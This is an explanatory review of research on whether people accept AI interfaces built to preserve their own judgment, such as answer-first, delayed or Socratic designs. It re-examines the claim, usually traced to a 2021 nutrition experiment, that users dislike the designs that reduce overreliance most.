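# User acceptance of AI designs that preserve human judgment

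## What are judgment-preserving AI designs, and what counts as accepting one?

A judgment-preserving AI design is an interface or procedure meant to keep people forming and checking their own views while an AI system helps with a task. Some of these designs ask for the person's answer before showing the AI's. Others hold back the AI's advice, reply with questions, or require a review before anything takes effect. All of them require more effort from the user than an ordinary interface does, and whether people tolerate that effort is a separate question from whether it benefits them.

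In a hypothetical case, a claims handler at an insurance company has to pay or refuse a claim for storm damage. The AI suggests refusing because it has misread the date on the policy. An ordinary screen shows the suggestion at the top, with a short explanation and an accept button below it, and a handler with forty claims left will probably press the button. On an effortful screen, the handler reads the file and enters "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the AI's suggestion. If the two differ, the handler has a reason to recheck the policy and may notice the AI's mistake. This adds a minute or two to every claim, including the many that the AI got right.

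### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a programmer may have doubts about a code assistant and still accept its insecure code to save time.

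Suppose the handler works through 20 claims and the AI gets 5 of them wrong:

| | Handler follows the AI | Handler rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong (5 claims) | 3 | 2 |
| AI is right (15 claims) | 13 | 2 |

The handler follows 3 of the 5 wrong suggestions, so overreliance is 3/5, or 60%. The handler rejects 2 of the 15 right ones, so underreliance is 2/15, or about 13%. Since the only options are to pay or to refuse, rejecting a wrong suggestion produces the right decision, and the handler makes 2 + 13 = 15 correct decisions out of 20. The AI alone would also have got 15 right, because the handler corrected two of its errors but introduced two others.

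Now suppose the effortful screen makes the same handler more suspicious, so they follow only 1 of the 5 wrong suggestions but reject 5 of the 15 right ones. Overreliance falls from 60% to 20%, underreliance rises from 13% to 33%, and the total number of correct decisions drops to 14. A study that reported only overreliance would make this look like a large success. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu warn in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, that steps which make people scrutinize AI output can also push them into underreliance, partly by lowering their opinion of the output as a whole.

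The simplest way to measure overreliance is to count how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong, but this includes mistakes they would have made on their own. If the handler would have wrongly refused one of those three claims without any AI, for example, that error still counts as reliance. Some researchers therefore count switches, cases in which a person drops their first answer and takes the AI's. For numerical estimates they use the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves toward the AI's figure. Someone who first puts a repair at 1,000 dollars, sees an AI estimate of 2,000 and settles on 1,500 has a weight of 0.5.

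Measuring switching or weight of advice requires recording a person's answer before they see the AI's. The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) had workers choose before they saw an AI recommendation, because a choice that matches a recommendation already on the screen could be the worker's own or the machine's. But asking for a first answer is a judgment-preserving design. Researchers who want to compare it with an ordinary interface cannot measure switching on the ordinary interface without asking for a first answer there too, which would make that interface judgment-preserving. They usually have to count agreement instead.

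The measures have two further limits. First, following a wrong answer can be reasonable. Passi and colleagues quote an example from earlier work in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person does well to follow the AI, but on the rare occasion when it fails, the standard measure still records overreliance. Second, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switching stop working as measures with chatbots. A chatbot's reply may be right in three sentences and wrong in the fourth, or may argue both sides and recommend nothing, and the user takes pieces of it over many turns. They propose substitutes such as the distance between a user's own draft and the final text, which measure how much a person took from the AI but not whether the person should have taken it.

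### The kinds of design

Many of these designs come from an idea in medicine called the cognitive forcing function, a step within a decision that makes the person think before accepting a suggestion. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements that a doctor rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Forcing functions act at the moment of the decision, unlike training courses on bias, which try to improve later decisions in general.

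Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI advice. They start from the common distinction in psychology between fast thinking, which relies on habit and shortcuts and works well for most daily decisions, and slow, deliberate thinking, which people use sparingly because it takes effort. They argue that people seldom weigh each AI suggestion separately and instead follow their general impression of how competent the system is. An explanation shown beside the suggestion may then do little except strengthen that impression. A forcing function is meant to interrupt this shortcut before it determines the person's decision.

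In the most common kind of design, the person answers before seeing the AI's output, as in the claims example. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, built a looser version for essay writing in *Who Thinks First?*. Their chatbot will discuss the topic from the start, but it will not write text until the user's own draft contains a position and at least one argument for it. A second AI model checks whether the draft meets this requirement.

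Advice on request is the lightest touch. The suggestion stays behind a button, and the person has to want it.

Delay designs make people wait for the AI's answer in the hope that they will form a view in the meantime, but waiting doesn't guarantee that they will. In a comparison group run by Su and colleagues, the chatbot unlocked after a set time, regardless of what the writer had done. Of the 60 people in this group whose chatbot unlocked, 38 had not yet written a position with a supporting argument, and 16 of those had written nothing.

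Other designs replace the answer with questions or hints. A Socratic tutor, for example, is a chatbot that guides users with questions. A milder form keeps the AI's claim and adds a question. For example, a claim that technology stocks give the best returns comes with a prompt to think of situations in which they would not.

Some designs give a partial answer and leave the rest to the user. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that produces one sentence per turn. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people judged whether a theme was present in a text. One of the study's designs lets users explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gives no recommendation for them to accept.

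Under compulsory review, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. The review happens outside the conversation with the AI, and an employer or regulator usually requires it. Of these designs, it is the easiest to comply with in form alone, because people can approve outputs without examining them.

A design does not preserve judgment just by requiring effort. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at opposite ends of the keyboard, and another hid its reply again every 15 seconds. Both raised the workload, and one participant described focusing on "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. The chatbot that asked only questions also took effort to use, but users put that effort into the argument.

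### Three measures of acceptance

Acceptance is how people receive a design, which researchers measure through ratings after use, choices between versions, and behavior during use. It is separate from how well people decide, since people can like a design and still decide badly with it. When the design people like best is not the one they perform best with, there is a performance-preference conflict, a pattern for which Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 nutrition experiment is known.

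Acceptance can be measured by how people rate a design in questionnaires. Buçinca and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I would like to use this system frequently", and used separate statements for trust, difficulty and complexity. Acceptance can also be measured by which design people choose when they can use either of two versions. ChatGPT users have had such a choice since July 2025, when OpenAI added Study Mode, an optional setting that works through a problem in steps. A third measure is what people do once they have the design, including whether they complete or avoid the step it asks of them, how many questions they send, and how much of the AI's text they keep.

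Ratings can conflict even within one questionnaire. Chen and Gero had 24 people write short passages with an ordinary chatbot, without AI, and with six chatbots designed to require more effort. Participants rated how much the writing felt like their own on a five-point scale. This ownership rating averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and was 2.25 points higher with a chatbot that only asked questions. But the question-only chatbot also scored significantly worse on mental demand, effort and frustration, so whether participants accepted it depends on which ratings are used. Another design, which required prompts of at least 20 words and returned about half as many words as it received, raised ownership by 1.92 points but increased frustration the most of the six. One participant got past the word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters.

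People's ratings of a design can also differ from how they use it, as in Su and colleagues' experiment. The 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day workweek with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot with the engagement-based unlock, or the timed version. Those with the engagement-based unlock reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but the researchers detected no difference in satisfaction with the essay, and ratings of how much the AI disrupted the writing were almost the same (3.17 and 3.09). However, the engagement-based group sent more than twice as many prompts, averaging 7.70 against 3.35. Of the 98 people who unlocked the mode that writes text directly, only 46 then sent it a prompt.

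Participants did more work without complaint, used the chatbot more, and mostly stayed out of the easier mode. This could mean they welcomed the design, but each result has a more ordinary explanation as well. Each participant used only one version, so nobody could compare the effortful chatbot with the ordinary one, and people who have not seen the quicker version may find nothing to object to in the slower one. All of them were paid 30 dollars for about an hour, so they had little reason to mind a few extra minutes of writing. They may have sent more prompts because they were interested, or because each reply gave them less. Users took 6.04 turns per task with Chen and Gero's one-sentence chatbot and 2.13 with the ordinary one, largely because they had to ask again for the next piece. The chatbot stayed in its guiding mode until the user clicked to change it, so some of the 52 people who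 never used the direct mode may have preferred the guidance, and others may have been nearly finished.

Ratings, choices and behavior give different results because they measure different things. A rating records how someone felt about a finished session, often with nothing to compare it with. A choice is a prediction of how well a design will work, made with its drawbacks in mind, and the default setting can influence it. Behavior depends on what the situation allows. An employee may hate a mandatory step but still complete it every day, while a student may like a tutor but close it the night before a deadline. Acceptance also depends on the task. One participant in Chen and Gero's study thought Socratic questions were useful for studying but wanted to be able to switch them off for writing.

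### Need for cognition

People also differ in their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists treat it as a fairly stable personality trait and measure it with a questionnaire. In a typical item, people rate how much they agree that they would prefer complex problems to simple ones. Because the questionnaire measures enjoyment of thinking, a person of high ability may still score low.

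Need for cognition matters here because an effortful design requires the kind of thinking that the questionnaire asks about. It may also affect whether the design works. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk among 373 participants, particularly among those low in need for cognition. Comparisons between "high" and "low" groups need some care because Buçinca and colleagues used only four questionnaire items and divided their participants at the median. "Low" in their results therefore means the lower half of one group of American online workers.

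## Where does the claim that people dislike the most protective designs come from?

Researchers who claim that people dislike the most protective designs often cite a single experiment, the 2021 nutrition study by Buçinca and colleagues. The team writes in the abstract that participants gave "the least favorable subjective ratings to the designs that reduced the overreliance the most". The experiment gives good evidence that forcing functions reduce overreliance, but much weaker evidence that people dislike them, because participants liked and trusted the forcing designs almost as much as the ordinary ones.

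### The task and the six designs

Judges and doctors are hard to recruit, so the researchers chose a decision about meals, which people could make without training. Each participant saw a photograph of a plate of food and made two choices. From a list of about ten ingredients, they picked the one highest in carbohydrates to remove. From another list of about ten, they picked a replacement low in carbohydrates and similar in flavor. The decision counted as fully correct only if both choices were the best available. Someone clicking at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about one time in ten and get both choices right about one time in a hundred.

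The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often and in what way it failed. On 75% of the plates, it identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. On the others, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing the second highest, which on these plates was always a low-carbohydrate food. For example, on a plate of rice, chicken and peas, the AI might miss the rice and suggest replacing the peas. The suggestion came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized, so participants could see that the rice was missing by comparing the list with the photograph.

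The AI also listed four replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity. To score similarity, the researchers divided the number of flavor molecules that two foods share by the total number found in at least one of them. They then ranked the replacements by the harmonic mean of the two figures, an average that stays low when either figure is low. A replacement that cut carbohydrates by 90% but had only 10% similarity would score 18%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average.

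Participants did the task with one or two of these designs:

| Design | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and its reasons, immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestion and reasons only after clicking a button |
| Answer first | The suggestion and reasons after giving an answer, with a chance to change it |
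| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and reasons |

The explanation and uncertainty designs are the ordinary ones, and the last three are the forcing functions. Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 plates, with a different design in each block. The first plate in a block was practice, and three of the other 12 had a wrong suggestion. Some participants, chosen at random, also got one of three exploratory designs that the paper leaves out of its results.

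### Fewer errors followed, but no better decisions overall

The table below shows the results when the AI was wrong about the ingredient. The no-AI column is for people who saw the same plates without any suggestion.

| AI wrong about the ingredient | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
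| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, and the share of correct answers more than tripled. Both differences were statistically significant. The share of other mistakes hardly changed, so the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient. This suggests that many people who followed a wrong suggestion could have done better if they had looked at the plate.

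Still, people using the forcing designs were right only about half as often as people with no AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points with the explanation designs, and the drop was 19 points smaller with the forcing designs.

The effect was also weaker on the full decision, which included choosing a replacement. People got both choices right on 18% of these plates without AI, 3% with explanations and 9% with forcing. The improvement from explanations to forcing was significant, but the drop from 30% to 26% in the share of people who followed the AI's whole suggestion could easily have been chance.

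Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing functions would improve decisions overall, but this did not happen. Across all plates, people made the full decision correctly 35% of the time with the explanation designs, 33% with the forcing designs, and 17% without AI. They found the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing. The AI was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have found the right ingredient more often by accepting every suggestion.

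The forcing designs helped when the AI's suggestions were wrong but not overall, so people using them must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages allow a rough estimate of how much worse. In a block of 12 plates, people with explanations found the right ingredient on about 6.7, of which about 0.2 came from the three plates with wrong suggestions. That leaves 6.5 of the other nine, or 72%. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. The gap is small and based on rounded figures, but it resembles the pattern in the claims example, in which the handler caught more of the AI's errors and rejected more of its good advice. A later experiment, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, also held back AI advice in three ways and found no significant improvement in overall performance.

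In the 2021 experiment, the three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another on any measure of performance, and neither did the two explanation designs. The abstract's reference to the designs that reduced overreliance "the most" therefore describes a difference between these two groups, and the data do not support a ranking of the five designs.

### What participants said about the designs

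After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs | Explanation against forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | Not significant |
| I trust this AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | Not significant |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | Not significant |
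| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Significant |

Participants liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, as the claim predicts. If people trusted both kinds of design equally, a trust gap at least this large would still turn up by chance about one time in eleven. With 199 participants, the experiment could have missed a small real difference, so these results do not show that people liked the two kinds equally.

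Any difference in liking between the forcing and explanation designs was small on average, with a measured gap of 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The forcing designs averaged 3.62, which is above the midpoint, and participants liked them significantly more than working without AI, by 0.49 points. "Disliked" is hard to defend for designs that people on average leaned toward wanting to use again. However, participants with a high need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

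The difficulty ratings were almost identical, which is surprising for designs meant to make people think harder. People rated a statement about the task, not the interface, so the ratings may have missed effort they attributed to the system. The forcing steps may also not have felt like much extra work.

Only the complexity ratings differed significantly, and people can find a system complex without disliking it. The forcing designs are a little more complex because they add a button, a delay or a second round of answering. It is also unclear what participants meant by "complex", because they gave the highest complexity rating to the version without AI, which was only a photograph and two lists. They may have been rating how much they had to work out for themselves.

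### The trade-off rests on correlations

The claim must come from a correlation in the paper, since average liking and trust barely differed. Buçinca and colleagues predicted that the less acceptable people found an interface, the better they would do when the AI was wrong, and the data supported this. Participants who gave higher ratings for liking and trust got fewer plates right when the AI was wrong. Those who rated the task as more difficult found the right ingredient more often on these plates, and those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong choice. In their discussion, the researchers conclude that people "performed best in conditions that they preferred and trusted the least".

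That conclusion is about designs, whereas the correlations relate each participant's rating to the same participant's score. The two can come apart. Suppose four participants each face three wrong suggestions. Two of them tend to trust machines, two are skeptical, and one of each type uses each kind of design:

| Participant | Liking | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, explanation design | 5 | 0 of 3 |
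| Skeptical, explanation design | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Trusting, forcing design | 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Skeptical, forcing design | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Both designs have an average liking of 4, but the forcing design doubles the number of errors caught, from two to four. Across the four participants, the correlation between liking and errors caught is about −0.89. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that people dislike protective designs, but the correlation comes entirely from differences between trusting and skeptical people.

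There is independent evidence that trust works this way. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which users of an AI assistant rated their trust after each interaction, and the researchers compared each rating with the user's behavior in the next interaction. Overreliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and was highest after ratings of 9 or 10. The researchers calculated these correlations from groups of interactions at each trust level, which tends to make them look stronger than they are for individuals. But they compared moments of higher and lower trust, not different interfaces, and found the same kind of correlation as Buçinca's team.

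Causation could also run the other way. Participants in the 2021 experiment gave their ratings after finishing a block. Someone who noticed that the AI had missed the rice would reject its suggestion, do well on that plate and then report less trust. Lower trust would be a reasonable response to a system that was wrong a quarter of the time, not a complaint about the button or the wait. The trust statement was about the AI's suggestions, not how the screen presented them.

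Participants who liked the system more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right. This correlation fits poorly with the idea that people did badly because they liked a design and relaxed. If liking the system had simply led them to accept its suggestions, they should have done better on those plates. More likely, people who found the task hard or paid less attention were more grateful for help.

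A trade-off between designs would require the same rating to differ between them and to correlate with catching the AI's errors, and no rating did both. Low liking, low trust and high difficulty all correlated with catching errors, but none of the three differed significantly between the explanation and forcing designs. Complexity did differ, but the researchers report no significant correlation between complexity and performance when the AI was wrong.

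The statement that people performed best in the conditions they preferred least does hold for the no-AI version. Participants who worked without suggestions did best on the plates that the AI got wrong, liked their version least and found the task hardest. If the correlations for liking and difficulty included their ratings, those ratings would have strengthened both. But removing the AI is not a forcing function, and it also halved the share of correct decisions overall.

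The correlations do support a narrower conclusion, that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people catch an AI's mistakes. The most satisfied users may even catch the fewest. A company whose staff rate a new AI tool highly has therefore learned little about whether they check its output. To show that protection itself makes people like a design less, an experiment has to compare average ratings between designs, or let the same people use both kinds and choose. The 2021 experiment compared averages, and the differences in liking and trust were too small to distinguish from chance.

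### A short session with paid crowd workers

The participants were American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The session took about 15 minutes on average and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches. Of the 260 people recruited, the researchers excluded 49 who chose ingredients that were not on the plate in more than 55% of their answers, and another 12 who saw only the exploratory designs. Removing careless answers was sensible, but it limited the ratings to people who were at least somewhat attentive. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how someone who wants to click through a task would react to a forcing step.

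In a fifteen-minute session, participants can find a step odd or annoying, but they can't learn how it feels on the two-hundredth claim of the week. Participants in the wait design spent six and a half minutes of the session looking at a processing message that gave a technical reason for the delay. An employee who knows that the software is deliberately holding back a finished answer may dislike the wait more, so the experiment may have underestimated dislike in this respect.

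Each rating relied on a single statement, and people interpret such statements differently, as the complexity scores suggest. Random error makes real differences harder to detect, which is another reason not to treat the non-significant results as proof that people liked the designs equally. Some participants had also never used both kinds of design, so they could not compare them.

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one low-stakes task, but they expect the results to generalize because experts making critical decisions also rely on shortcuts. They warn that systems with forcing functions may be adopted less "because users will resist using them". The experiment did not test this, since participants could not refuse a design or switch to another.

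### How later papers report the result

Later accounts word the claim more strongly. In *Optimizing Decision-Maker's Intrinsic Motivation for Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, a summary of her doctoral research, Buçinca (2024) writes that "people disliked these interventions" and suggests this was because the designs forced them to think instead of motivating them to. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, repeats the statement and attributes it to her. Neither account mentions that the average difference in liking was 0.16 points and not significant.

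Other researchers have added details that the 2021 experiment did not measure. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the designs that reduced overreliance most as "often perceived as frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". Participants in 2021 rated complexity, but they were not asked whether a design was frustrating or cumbersome. Ghosh and colleagues also describe the 2021 designs as requiring people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, which none of the three did. In their own experiment, with 214 participants, questions about the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load, although participants thought a different set of questions was more helpful.

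Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, cite the 2021 paper as showing that forcing functions "are rated as less useful" than quicker interfaces. Usefulness was not among the four statements either. Their software drafts literature reviews and makes researchers approve the output at set points. Of the 63 people who tried it, 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking, and the average usability rating across all 63 was 3.78 out of 5. Islam and colleagues interpret this as consistent with a known tension between protecting people and pleasing them, and the citation matters to that argument. But every participant used the version with checkpoints, so the survey cannot show whether the checkpoints made the software less popular.

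## Have later experiments found the same conflict?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed answers. In one, the advice people liked best was not the most helpful, but some of the most useful advice was also the quickest to use. In two others, the better design doesn't seem to have put off the people it helped. Several designs that took more effort to use did not improve people's decisions at all, so disliking them would not show a conflict between what people like and what helps them.

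### The best-liked advice gave no significant gain

The clearest gap between liking and performance comes from a fact-checking experiment, *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026). In it, 98 people judged 40 claims, such as the false claim that Phil Knight, a co-founder of Nike, created ASICS. Participants marked each claim true or false and said how sure they were. They could then submit the answer or ask for advice and revise it. After submitting, they learned immediately whether they were right.

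The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, with five claims for each style. At the end, participants ranked the styles by preference.

| Style | What the advice did | Gain in accuracy after advice | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | Stated the key fact | Significant | Middle |
| Step-by-step explanation | Led through the reasoning | 21.6 points, significant | Middle |
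| Related facts | Added background that drew attention away from the key point | 10.3 points, not significant | Highest |
| Socratic questions | Asked about what was missing | None | Middle |
| Competing readings | Gave a fact, then questions that cast doubt on it | Not significant | Among the lowest |
| Absurd details | Mixed obvious nonsense into the facts | 17.7 points, significant | Not high |
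| Missing facts | Left out the key information | 13.2 points, significant | Middle |
| Misleading advice | Argued for a wrong reading | Significant | Among the lowest |

Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Participants significantly preferred advice that gave related facts to each of the other seven styles, and one called it quick and uncomplicated. However, the gain of about 10 points with related facts just missed statistical significance (p = 0.088). Direct advice and step-by-step explanations both produced clear gains but ranked in the middle for preference. This is a conflict between performance and preference, although it does not mean that the favorite style was useless.

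This conflict also differs from the one people usually cite the 2021 nutrition experiment for. Direct advice was the fastest style, and participants rated it the easiest to use. If they had only wanted to avoid effort, they should have ranked it first. Their favorite style took about seven seconds longer per claim, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Sabouri and colleagues credit direct advice with the largest gains in one passage and the step-by-step explanation in another. The largest figure they report is 21.6 points, for the step-by-step explanation.

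The comparison between styles has two weaknesses. Each style always came with the same five claims, so a style could look good because its claims were easy to correct. Also, 26 of the 40 claims were false, so marking every claim false would have scored 65%, more than participants scored before seeing any advice. Advice that made people suspicious could therefore raise their scores without helping them tell true claims from false ones. This may be why nonsense and misleading arguments appeared to help, a possibility the researchers also raise.

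Every style also came with two of the forcing functions from 2021, because participants had to answer first and saw the advice only if they asked for it. They asked on 77% of the claims. Since all the styles ranked worked this way, the rankings can't show whether people would have preferred to see the advice immediately.

### Better designs that people did not clearly dislike

Ghosh and colleagues also report a conflict, between two kinds of question about an AI's plan, but their data support it only weakly.

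Their online participants worked on five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. For each task, the AI gave a step-by-step plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered the questions, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted accepting work with a planted error as overreliance.

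One group of 45 answered assumption prompts, which asked what the AI must have taken for granted when it chose a particular step. A second group of 50 answered what-if prompts, which asked them to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group of 59 answered both sets, and a fourth group of 60 only clicked a button to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumption prompts and highest with the what-if prompts, a significant difference, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompts. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of question worked better than another, but not that either worked better than no question. The four groups reported similar mental load, with no measurable increase from the assumption prompts.

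Ghosh and colleagues write that participants found the what-if prompts more helpful, but in the online ratings, the two groups that each answered one set did not differ significantly. The group that answered both sets rated its prompts significantly more helpful than either of those groups did. Its overreliance was not significantly different from any other group's.

The interviews are evidence against a conflict. Twelve other people tried the assumption prompts, the what-if prompts and the version with no prompts while talking to a researcher. Six preferred the assumption prompts, four the what-if prompts, and one no prompts. Seven said the version without prompts was the least useful. For everyday tools, five wanted assumption prompts, three what-if prompts, two both, and two neither. So people who could compare the designs tended to prefer the questions that had worked better online. But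 the group was very small, and some people may not want to tell a researcher on a video call that they would rather skip the thinking.

There is also a problem with the accuracy results, which cover all five tasks and count both missed errors and false alarms. The paper compares raw scores and then fits a mixed model, a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. The two analyses put the groups in exactly opposite orders:

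| Group | Order by raw accuracy | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption prompts | Highest | 33% |
| Both sets | Second | 42% |
| No prompts | Third | 52% |
| What-if prompts | Lowest | 58% |

In the model, the assumption prompts have an odds ratio of 0.45 compared with no prompts, so the odds of an accurate judgment were less than half as high. At that ratio, an accuracy of 52% (odds of about 1.08) would fall to about 33% (odds of 0.49). Taken at face value, this means the assumption prompts made people's judgments much less accurate, even though they did best in the raw comparison.

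A likely explanation is that the researchers fitted the model to mistakes instead of correct answers. In the raw scores, people did worse on the tasks with planted errors, but in the model they did better on them. In the model, open-minded people are also less accurate, which would be odd. If the labels are reversed, accuracy becomes 67% with the assumption prompts and 48% without, and both oddities disappear. The model would then be consistent with the raw results, as Ghosh and colleagues say it is. However, they define the outcome as a correct answer, and a separate test in the paper finds no significant difference between the assumption prompts and no prompts. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether the assumption prompts are better than none.

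In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that sometimes gives no advice. They analyzed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two decisions it replied "No advice available." The researchers picked those two decisions at random so that they could study how people respond to a selective adviser without also improving its advice.

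On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice. They split participants by how highly they rated their own financial skills:

| | Always advised | Sometimes not advised |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice, top 30% in self-rated skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Followed the advice, everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden (1 to 5), top 30% | 2.64 | 2.14 |
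| Mental burden (1 to 5), everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The effects on following advice and on burden both differed significantly between the two groups. The 5-point fall among everyone else was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, holding back advice also improved confident participants' final answers compared with its effect on the others. Confident participants found the selective AI less tiring and used it better, so there was no conflict for them. This may be because the design gave them less to process, whereas most forcing functions add a step.

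Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people followed the advice more often because of the lower burden, but they estimate that the burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. The AI always recommended a good option, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. People who become more willing to follow a correct AI may also become more willing to follow a wrong one.

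### Effortful designs that did not help

In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 18 seconds longer on a claim with Socratic questions than with direct advice, but their accuracy did not improve. The task helps explain why. For the claim about Phil Knight, the Socratic prompt was to consider how Nike and ASICS are connected, which may remind people of the answer but doesn't help if they never knew it. Many of the claims depended on a single fact in this way.

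Advice that offered competing readings of a claim did no better. For the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, the advice asked whether his birthplace, Narrows, was part of Atlanta, and whether he could have been born in the country of Georgia. Participants ranked this style among the lowest, and one eventually ignored the questions and relied on the statement before them. The gain in accuracy was not significant, which is consistent with the low ranking. Participants also became more confident after every style of advice, including those that had not significantly improved their accuracy.

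The group that answered the what-if prompts had the highest overreliance of the four, although it was not significantly higher than with no prompts. Several interviewees said the questions made them think more deeply, but one called them "more mental work than I expected". Many responded by double-checking the plan instead of working through what would happen if a step failed. Adding the what-if prompts to the assumption prompts made people feel more helped without improving their judgments.

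Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested three steps on a workplace task. They asked 34 employees of a large company to write answers to eight questions each, on topics such as parental leave and travel rules, using a company document and an AI's suggested answer. On four of the questions, the AI's answer sounded relevant but had no basis in the document. Depending on their group, employees wrote their own answer first, read the document first, or saw colored highlights on the passages most similar to the AI's answer. Each employee's step applied to only half the questions.

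The steps improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the AI's false answers, which was their main purpose. Some employees wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two disagreed. For example, someone might correctly write that a request takes two weeks and then paste in a sentence saying it takes four. Writing an answer first protects people only if they then compare it with the AI's and reject one of them. They have to choose when the decision is yes or no, but they can keep both answers in a written reply.

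With only about eleven people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The highlights also did not require people to do anything, so the three steps are not equally good tests of cognitive forcing.

### How the method shapes the answer

These experiments disagree partly because they asked different people different questions under different conditions:

| Experiment | Versions each person used | Length of session |
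|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues (essay writing) | One | About an hour |
| Ghosh and colleagues, online | One | About an hour |
| Ghosh and colleagues, interviews | Three | An hour |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Eight | An hour |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | One | 15 minutes |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Two, with and without a step | 30 minutes |

People who use only one version, like the essay writers in Su and colleagues' experiment, have little to judge it against, but those who use several notice differences. Ranking the versions can make small differences look large. Someone who likes all eight styles of advice still has to put one last, so a low rank does not mean they would refuse to use it.

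The two methods match different situations, so neither is simply better. Employees whose familiar software gains a compulsory step will compare the new version with the old one. New employees can't make that comparison and may see the step as part of the job.

Using several versions can also change how people behave with each one. In the experiment with company documents, employees who sometimes had to write their own answer used more of the AI's text on the questions where they didn't have to. Ashktorab and colleagues think the employees were making up for the earlier effort. People may therefore rely more on an ordinary version when it is tested next to an effortful one than when it is tested alone, which would make the effortful version look more protective. The interviews about AI plans had a similar problem, because participants repeated the same two main tasks with each version and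 already knew the drafts by the third time.

Ratings also depend on whether people know how well they did. If they don't, their ratings mostly reflect how the session felt. In the finance experiment, nobody found out whether they or the AI had been right, as often happens in real financial and medical decisions. Feedback could help people appreciate a design that annoyed them but caught their mistakes.

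The fact-checkers received feedback after every claim, but their preferences still did not follow their accuracy. They had little chance of noticing the difference, because a style that raises accuracy by 10 percentage points more than another produces only half an extra correct answer on average over five claims, which nobody could distinguish from luck. The benefit can be even harder to see at work. If a forcing step prevents one bad decision in every hundred, an insurance claims handler is interrupted a hundred times to avoid perhaps one mistake, and may never learn that it was avoided.

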